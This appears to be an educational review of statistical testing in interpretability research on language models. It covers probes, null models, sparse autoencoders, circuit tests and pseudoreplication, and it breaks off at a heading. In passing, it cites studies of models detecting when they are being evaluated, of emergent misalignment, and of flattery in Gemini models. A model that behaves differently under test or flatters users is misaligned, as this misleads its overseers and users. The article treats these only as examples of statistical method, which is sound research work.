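# Statistical testing and reporting in interpretability research on language models

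## What interpretability studies measure and why the measurements need testing

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained artificial intelligence system between its input and its output. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. The procedure such a model uses to complete a sentence comes from training rather than design, and its developers usually cannot say how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some practical goal, such as closer control.

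A typical study measures something inside the model and concludes from the result that the model represents a concept or depends on a component. Statistical testing checks whether the result supports that conclusion. The result may come from chance or from a property of the data that nobody meant to measure, and a researcher who takes several hundred measurements will find some high values whatever the model does.

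### Inside a language model

A language model takes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most models that researchers study have between 12 and 100 layers. A token's vector as it moves through the layers is called the residual stream. Each layer computes two contributions and adds them to this vector, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between tokens. In "the rusty chain", for example, a head can carry information about "rusty" to the position of "chain". The feed-forward network works on each token separately. The numbers at any of these points are the model's activations. Because the layers add to the residual stream, researchers can split the final prediction into contributions from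 individual components, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains in its survey of the field's methods.

The most common measurement is probe accuracy. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the activations at one layer. Its score is the accuracy, or the correlation between predicted and true values, on held-out items. A high score means that the information can be extracted from the activations, but Zhang and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

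In representational similarity analysis, the researcher computes the distance between a model's vectors for every pair of items, such as the 780 pairs formed by 40 nouns, then correlates this table of distances with a table for the same pairs from another source. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) built the second table from 9,880 judgements in which German speakers picked the odd word out of three. The correlations with five language models ranged from 0.14 to 0.53.

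Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues scrambled the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

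A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. They call the circuit faithful if the model still shows the behaviour when they switch off or replace everything outside it.

Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that re-express a vector of activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector. Some features respond to things a person can name, such as food, and a study may report how strongly a feature responds to one kind of text compared with another.

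### The grid of results

Researchers usually repeat each of these measurements at every layer, often for every head or feature, in several models and on several sets of prompts. Testing four models with 32 layers each on three datasets gives 4 × 32 × 3 = 384 results. If each layer has 32 attention heads, scored separately, the count rises to 12,288. Such a study includes only four models, even if it uses millions of activations.

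Papers usually show the grid as a curve over layers or as a heat map, and the main claim is often about the plot's shape, such as the layer where the curve peaks. Such a claim depends on many cells and on which cells the researchers chose to compute.

### A probe for concreteness

Concreteness is the degree to which a word refers to something the senses can perceive, so "apple" is high in concreteness and "justice" is low. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, looked for this property in four openly available models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. They took 25,000 Wikipedia sentences containing nouns that people had rated for concreteness from 1 to 5, and prompted each model with a question about how concrete the noun was. They trained a small neural network at every layer to predict the human rating from the activations at the last token of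 the prompt. When the prompt included the sentence, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model. When it contained the noun alone, the correlation was 0.98. The correlations were already high in the earliest layers, and Ghosh and Jiang concluded that models encode concreteness there.

Concrete words also tend to be shorter. English took many of its abstract nouns from Latin and its descendants, and it makes others by adding prefixes and suffixes, as in "enlightenment" from "light". *Arbitrary Symbolism in Natural Language Revisited* (Reilly, Westbury and colleagues, 2012) reports that, across about 2,877 English nouns, imageability correlated at −0.36 with both the number of speech sounds and the number of syllables. Imageability is the ease with which a word calls up a mental picture, and is closely related to concreteness. Other features of a word's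 form are also related to concreteness. In *Revisiting the concreteness effect*, Kearney, McMahon and colleagues (2025) found that surface features predicted 25% of the variance in concreteness ratings among words with a single meaningful part, and 43% once they added words with several. People seem to rely on the pattern too. In one of Reilly and colleagues' experiments, participants were more likely to misjudge long words such as "apartment" as abstract and short ones such as "fate" as concrete.

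Language models generally split long words into more tokens than short ones, so their activations almost certainly contain some information about word length. A probe that seems to detect meaning may therefore rely partly on word length.

### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 200 nouns that were not in its training data, and its predictions correlate with the human ratings at 0.20. This correlation is the effect size, which measures how strong the relation is. The null hypothesis is the specific claim that nothing of interest is going on, here that the true correlation is zero.

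The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.005, so unrelated predictions and ratings would give a correlation at least this far from zero in roughly one study out of 200. The calculation also assumes that the nouns are independent observations and that nobody chose this result for its small p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value signals a poor fit between the data and the full set of assumptions, but does not identify which assumption is at fault. Probably the most common misreading is that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

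A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. For the 200 nouns, it runs from 0.06 to 0.33. If researchers repeated the study many times and its assumptions held, 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true correlation. This does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

Many researchers declare an effect when the p-value is at or below a cut-off, usually 0.05. At 0.05, a probe with no real signal will give a false positive one time in 20. In a grid of 384 results with no real effects, about 19 would be false positives, so large grids need a correction for the number of tests.

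A false negative is a real effect that the test misses. With 40 nouns instead of 200, the same correlation of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.22 and a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.48. The interval contains zero but also correlations more than twice as large as the observed one, so 40 nouns are too few to conclude that the model does not encode concreteness. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If the true correlation is 0.20, power is about 24% with 40 nouns and about 81% with 200.

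None of these quantities accounts for word length, which is a confound, meaning a third variable that is related to both measured variables and can produce the association between them. If the figure from Reilly and colleagues carries over, the predictions of a probe that depended only on length would correlate with the ratings at about 0.36, and on 200 nouns the p-value would be below one in a million. The researcher would correctly reject the hypothesis of no relation, even though the probe had not found meaning.

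By the same arithmetic, a probe with access to all the surface features in Kearney and colleagues' analysis could reach a correlation of roughly 0.66, the square root of 0.43. Ghosh and Jiang report 0.98, so surface form is unlikely to explain the whole result, provided that the nouns in their test set were new to the probe. It is unclear how much of the correlation form does explain. They report no control for word length in their main text, and they acknowledge that the direction they extract for concreteness may also encode correlated properties. Iaia and colleagues controlled for word length, word frequency and similarity of spelling, and still detected concreteness in four of their five models. Their correlations were much lower, at 0.17 to 0.30, but they used a different measurement, older models and only 40 nouns.

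### What differs from psychology and medicine

Most of this vocabulary comes from sciences that study people, but data are much easier to collect from a language model. The human judgements in the German study required 40 participants, each of whom worked through 247 word triplets, whereas collecting activations for another thousand nouns takes only a little computing time. A researcher with a borderline result can usually collect more prompts, so low power is often avoidable. However, large samples also make very small effects statistically significant. With 25,000 independent items, a correlation of 0.02, which hardly anyone would care about, has a p-value of about 0.002.

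Researchers can also alter any component of a model and run the same sentence again with everything else unchanged, a degree of control that Sharkey and colleagues call "simply not possible in biological systems". And they can build null models, which are systems that lack the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that these are easy to make, the simplest being the same network with random weights.

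The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

Interpretability researchers can search many places in a model, and in many ways. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads and, by one common way of counting, 32,491 edges between components. A circuit can be any subset of those edges, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits. Researchers must also choose how to switch components off, which score to use and where to set the threshold. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of such choices, all drawn from published implementations, on the task of completing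 a sentence with the right one of two names. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale summarised each circuit by its size and its main location in the model, and 73% of pairs of summaries disagreed. The most common summary placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but among circuits of equal size 27% of pairs still disagreed, which is a lot when all the choices are defensible. The experiment covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

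*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that studies seldom report uncertainty estimates or stability checks for circuit results. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or generalises. It also invites statisticians to develop methods for screening thousands of neurons at once.

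Someone who reads that a model encodes concreteness in its early layers can test the claim with six questions, best asked in this order:

1. Compared with what? A correlation of 0.36 is far from zero, but word length alone might produce it.
2. How many independent observations are there? The same noun may occur in many of the sentences.
3. What else could explain it? Concrete nouns differ from abstract ones in spelling and origin as well as length.
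4. How many places did the researchers search? The best of 384 results is weaker evidence than one they had named in advance.
5. Does it hold on other subsets? If the probe works on meaning, it should still work among nouns that all have six letters.
6. What does a null result show? With 40 nouns and a true correlation of 0.20, very little.

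## Choosing what a result is compared with

A statistical test can only rule out the null hypothesis that the researcher chose. A probe for concreteness that scores better than guessing may still be relying on word length, and a probe trained on a network with random weights might score just as well. Each possibility needs its own comparison. The comparisons below run roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, although the order can change with the task.

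### Chance and shuffled labels

The weakest null hypothesis is that the probe does no better than a rule that ignores the activations. For a probe that classifies words, the usual rule is to give every word the most common class. If 70% of the test nouns are concrete, calling every noun concrete scores 70%, so a probe accuracy of 72% means little even though it is well above one half. Chance performance can also differ from what researchers expect, so they should measure it instead of assuming it. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that randomly constructed circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2, rather than 0, on two multiple-choice exams.

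To build a null from shuffled labels, the researcher randomly reassigns the concreteness ratings to the nouns, retrains the probe, records its score and repeats this many times. The activations, the number of nouns and the flexibility of the probe stay the same, so the shuffled scores show how well this probe does on these data when the ratings are unrelated to the nouns. But shuffling removes every relation between words and ratings, including any that comes from word length, so a probe that reads only length will easily beat the shuffled scores.

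*PhysSAE* (2026) gives an extreme case from networks trained to solve equations in physics. The concepts it looked for vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, and every concept beat its shuffled versions by more than five standard deviations. The study concluded that this null was useless for its purpose and instead compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. It counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of their scores. A probe for topic in text would probably beat a token-by-token shuffle for the same reason, since neighbouring tokens usually share a topic.

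### Control tasks and text baselines

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. A part-of-speech probe, for example, can learn the usual tag for each word, such as "verb" for "walk". In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. The researcher creates a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and labelling the whole dataset with these tags, then trains the same kind of probe on it. They reasoned that because the tags have no linguistic content, a probe can score well on the control task only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

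A high score on the random tags need not come from the probe alone, because activations identify the word and the word determines its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the study's experiments had suggested the opposite. The study traced the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags.

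Researchers still use control tasks, but now often design them to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can only learn by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes beat the within-position shuffle, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the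 other. The equivalent for concreteness would be to shuffle ratings only among nouns of the same length.

A researcher can also leave the model out and predict the property from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires this comparison alongside random labels, using the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score from simple inputs the floor and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling, and reports how far the probe gets from one to the other:

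(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to four well-known probing studies. For most of them, the floor came from short sequences of letters or words in the input. For Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, it came from recording who placed each disc and ignoring any later flips. Some of the published results were far above the floor, and others were not above it.

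| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Locations within New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user (accuracy) | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board as own, opponent's or empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of Spanish translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |

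For places around the world, the letters in a name alone predicted location with an R² of 0.61, meaning they accounted for 61% of the variation, presumably because spelling reflects language and language reflects region. On world and US places, the published probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A high baseline does not show that the model lacks the information. In the study of user attributes, the conversations had been written to reveal the attribute, and Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

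### Random directions and random networks

A linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space, and a researcher can compare it with random directions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for probes that separate tests of a model from ordinary use. The trained directions reached an AUROC of 0.7 or more, while random ones stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. The random directions would average near 0.5 on almost any data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3 and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. The narrow spread around that average is more informative, because it shows that few random directions separate the two sets of texts. The comparison does not show which difference between the texts the trained directions detect. The texts came from a benchmark and a collection of real conversations, which may differ in style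 as well as in purpose.

Another kind of null applies a random rotation to all the activations. This is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because the rotation mixes them together. It is not useful for testing claims about what a linear probe can decode, because an ordinary linear probe will score the same as before once its weights are rotated to match.

The effect of an intervention can be compared with the effect of disturbing randomly chosen components to the same degree. *Prune to Probe* (2026) discards any state in which random interventions have a large effect, even if the targeted intervention has a much larger effect, on the grounds that such a state is sensitive to disturbance in general.

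Networks with random weights are usually harder to beat than random directions, because the researcher trains a new probe on each network. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compared small language models with recordings of brain activity, distinguishes the random-network baseline from a shuffle. Comparing a trained model with a random network shows whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the division of text into tokens, and the fitted readout. Random networks often do well because they still give each word its own vector, and enough of the difference between words survives the later layers for a probe to learn which words go with which label.

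Researchers can randomise the whole network, which tests only whether training mattered at all. They can also randomise only the layers and keep the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. This tests whether the trained layers add anything to what the model stores about single tokens. Trained embeddings contain a lot of information about words, so a network that keeps them can be a stricter baseline.

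### A p-value from null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns these comparisons into a formal test. The researcher builds B null models, for example 100 copies of the network with different random weights, and runs the same analysis on every one. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models reaches the observed score, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of 100 null models reach it, p = 3/101, or about 0.030.

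The added 1 counts the observed result as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed network is another draw from the same distribution, with a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first among 21. Without the added 1, the first example would give a p-value of zero, which 20 comparisons cannot justify. The test is valid for any number of null models, but a small number limits what it can detect. With 20, a single null score above the observed one raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, however far ahead the trained network is.

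### The salmon and three probing experiments

The salmon study was a poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They divided a scan of the fish into 8,064 small volumes and tested each one at a threshold of 0.001, which would produce about eight false positives if the statistical model were correct. They found 16 positive results, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity. None remained after they corrected for the number of tests, even at a threshold of 0.25.

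*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this kind of error by passing 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. Some of the internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive, at p-values below 0.05. A correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon. The correction does not help when a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. Three larger experiments test for such cases.

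The first used 1,000 of the film-review sentences. At each layer of the trained BERT, a linear probe predicted sentiment from the average of the token vectors. The probe did much better than random guessing at every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even an average of random token vectors carries information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger sample might show a statistically distinguishable difference there.

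In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences, and the results were again compared with those from 100 random copies. Only the middle layers remained significantly above the null. The effects had looked much larger when compared with the most-common-class baseline.

The third examined the same geographical coordinates as Garg, but in pythia-160m, a small open model. The 100 null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights in every layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the geographical information that the probe could read was therefore already in the embeddings. By the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations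 above the null models. This is strong evidence of a difference, but not necessarily of a large one, because the 100 random networks all scored nearly the same and so even a small gap spans many standard deviations.

The test in the second experiment measures the trained network's improvement over the null models. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the null models have it too. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the early and late layers of BERT contain no information about parts of speech. Similarly, if a concreteness probe did no better on a trained network than on a random one, there would be no evidence that training had made concreteness easier to read from the activations, but they could still contain information about it.

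### When several explanations pass

The paper distinguishes four problems that can make a result misleading. Estimation error includes variation across random seeds, datasets or settings, as well as failure to correct for multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind the researcher allowed fits poorly, as when a researcher uses a linear probe to look for something the model stores in a nonlinear form. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last problem is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept but reports that the network computes it. Ordinary statistical practice addresses estimation error, and good null models address much of the mismatch, but neither addresses non-identifiability, which the paper regards as the deepest of the four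 problems.

It illustrates the problem using a system small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal components, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so it always equals X. Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside the candidate circuit to 0. The output still equals X if the candidate contains A, B or both. If it contains neither, the output is always 0, which is wrong when X is 1.

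Three circuits are therefore perfectly faithful, and with enough inputs each would perform significantly better than the empty circuit at any significance level. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no other general preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the system unchanged. A researcher who tested only A would have a highly significant result but an incomplete account of the mechanism.

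A different experiment settles the question, which more data of the original kind could not do. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every outcome.

Large networks have redundant pathways, and later components sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, as part of a workflow that also covers uncertainty, null models and the scope of the claim.

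### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a few features from a large dictionary. People can often say what a feature responds to, and this had seemed to be direct evidence of meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether features can be interpreted this way only if the model has learned something. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with noise of matching mean and variance, another replaced all but the embeddings, and the third was the model before training.

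Heap and colleagues then scored 100 features from each autoencoder automatically. A large language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model then used this description to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in new examples. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As another control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that no word had a consistent vector. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

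The features did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds only to the word "apple" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about apples.

The overlap was weaker in the smallest model, where random networks scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the current title more precisely attributes the problem to the metrics.

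Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In some of their baselines, the directions that represent features stayed at or near random values. In another, the patterns that activate each feature were random. On activations from trained models, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Their scores were also close for detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

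One of the baselines is only partly random, because each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point during training. In a space of thousands of dimensions, that leaves considerable room for learning. But the researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. High scores on the standard measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

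### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), the main statistical reference for circuits, sets out three properties of an ideal circuit and a test for each.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on individual prompts. Its null hypothesis is that each outperforms the other equally often, to within 10 percentage points. The independence test uses a permutation test to compare the full model with what remains after the circuit is removed. Its null hypothesis is that their performances are unrelated.

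The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times to estimate the effect of removing an unnecessary connection. The null hypothesis for each connection in the original circuit is that removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any connection, after correction for the number tested, the circuit is not minimal.

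In all three tests the null hypothesis describes the ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject that hypothesis, which reverses the usual burden of proof. A test with too few prompts would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

In two more flexible tests, rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence for the circuit. The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of all such circuits, and to reject this at the 0.05 level, the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. The partial necessity test checks in the same way whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

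They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from small networks that other researchers had compiled from written programs, so the true circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared. The two-names circuit supplies "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a computer program's documentation.

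| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Two names | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Necessity, against random circuits from the rest of the model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | fail |

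None of the four circuits from trained models met all three ideal criteria. About half the connections in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the two-names circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. All four circuits were still far better than random ones. The two-names and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the whole model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

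Removing components may be an unreliable test of whether they are necessary, because the result depends on how researchers remove them. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with activations from altered prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit on the two-names and greater-than tasks. This did not happen when they set the removed activations to zero.

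These tests date from October 2024 and cover only small models, up to GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) later used random circuits as a baseline too. It compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. By the formula above, each circuit has a p-value of about 0.01. When every circuit passes so easily, the null is probably too weak to distinguish good circuits from mediocre ones, because connections picked at random seldom form an unbroken route from input to output.

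*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used a stricter version. It selected sets of attention heads on one group of prompts, then compared them on new prompts with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Removing a selected set lowered the model's score by 0.74, while removing random sets raised it by 0.02. Keeping only a circuit of 189 heads raised the score 0.89 above the intact model's, while keeping only a random set lowered it by 0.64. The circuit easily beats the random sets, but it would probably fail the equivalence test of Shi and colleagues because it outperforms the model.

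Circuits can change with small changes in the data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees of stability, and on three language tasks its circuits matched the best accuracy of an earlier method with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested claims about circuit size, for example that a set of at most three attention heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. Researchers usually estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the true rate is 89.5%, the claim is false, but an estimate from 100 prompts will still exceed 90% about 39% of the time. In six models of the GPT-2 family, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

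They instead use a test that continues until the evidence is sufficient. The null hypothesis is that no candidate set of heads exceeds the threshold. After each prompt, the test compares how well the data fit this hypothesis and the alternatives, and it accepts the claim only when the data fit the alternatives at least 20 times better. This keeps the probability of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, no matter when the test stops. In 3,600 runs on claims that were false by a small margin, it accepted none. The number of prompts it needs grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance makes that number about four times as large.

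He and colleagues then applied it to seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, registering in advance each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need. The test accepted 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller set was enough took many more, because the test had to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in one model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

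## Counting independent observations, from tokens to models

The tests described so far give correct p-values only if the observations are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. Data from language models seldom meet this condition. A researcher may write 50 prompts, sample several responses to each and record the activations at every token. Tokens in one response share a subject and a style, and responses to one prompt share its difficulty. The unit of analysis is whatever the researcher counts as one independent observation. Pseudoreplication is the error of choosing too small a unit, such as counting tokens when only the responses are independent.

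Pseudoreplication is hard to notice because it usually leaves the estimate unchanged while exaggerating its precision. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of rules for scoring predictions, shows this by testing the same differences at two levels. The result was significant with 90 pairs of scores, but some pairs were repeat readings of the same training run, which made the count about ten times too high. With the correct count, the result was not significant.

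Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. One set of 5,200 generated answers came from only 8 questions, with 650 answers per question. Treating the answers as independent could make the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) too small by a factor of up to √650, or about 25. Nadaf computes each statistic within a question, then tests across questions.

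### Where the dependence comes from

Answers can be correlated for more than one reason. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a language model answered up to 116 survey questions in the role of each of 2,700 biographical profiles, or personas. Each answer shares its persona with up to 115 others and its question with up to 2,699 others. When the analysis accounted for both kinds of overlap, the large effects of a persona's ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age were no longer statistically significant.

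Prompts from one template have a similar problem, because they may differ by only a word or two. A thousand sentences that fill the same ten templates with different nouns provide little evidence about how the model treats an eleventh template.

Parts of a model can also depend on one another. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy a fact from much earlier in a text, with the other heads in LLaMA-2-7B. The 42 retrieval heads scored higher on a measure based on the size of a head's weights. A test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007. Heads in the same layer read the same input, so Bayram instead shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" within each layer, and the p-value rose to 0.43. Bayram attributes the difference to pseudoreplication. But shuffling within layers also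 holds depth constant, so the first result may partly reflect that retrieval heads and large weights both tend to occur in certain layers.

Across 45 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from one OLMo-2 training run, Bayram found that the number of retrieval heads rose as the average weight measure fell, with a correlation of −0.75. Each checkpoint closely resembles the one before it, so the checkpoints are not independent observations. Treating them as independent would give a p-value below one in ten million, which would overstate the evidence. Two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Bayram reports the correlation as a description and does not claim that either change came first.

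Pooling data from several responses can inflate a correlation in the same way. One researcher had two tables for each of 20 responses, each a written chain of reasoning. Both tables described how strongly the sentences depended on one another, one using changes in the model's output and the other using the text. Each table had between 1,000 and 40,000 entries, so pooling them would have produced a correlation over more than 100,000 points and a tiny p-value. Such a p-value could appear even if the relation were positive in 11 responses and negative in 9. The researcher instead computed one correlation per response and found that 18 of the 20 were positive. If each sign were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.0004, compared with 0.82 for a split of 11 to 9.

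### The design effect

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. At 0, two tokens from one response are no more alike than two tokens from different responses, and at 1 they are identical. When every group has m members, grouping multiplies the variance of the overall average by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

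*GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, traces this formula to the statistician Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

Suppose a researcher has 50 responses of 200 tokens each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the 10,000 tokens carry about as much information as 165 independent tokens. A confidence interval that ignores the grouping is too narrow by a factor of √60.7, or about 7.8.

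Longer responses would hardly help, because the effective sample size could not exceed 50 / 0.3, or about 167, however many tokens each response contained. If the researcher instead took 10 tokens from each of 1,000 responses, the design effect would be 3.7, and the same 10,000 tokens would give an effective sample size of about 2,700.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, applies the formula to its own data. Its original analysis treated 8,830 responses as independent, although they came from the same 350 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The published intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main effects were large enough to keep their direction, and a test across the 350 prompts still gave a very small p-value.

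The formula assumes that any two members of a group are equally alike, so it is only approximate for tokens, which are more like their neighbours than like distant tokens. It also applies to averages and to comparisons between groups. If a researcher measures two conditions on the same prompts, differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out, so an analysis that uses the pairing can be more precise than one that ignores it.

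### Probes that recognise the response

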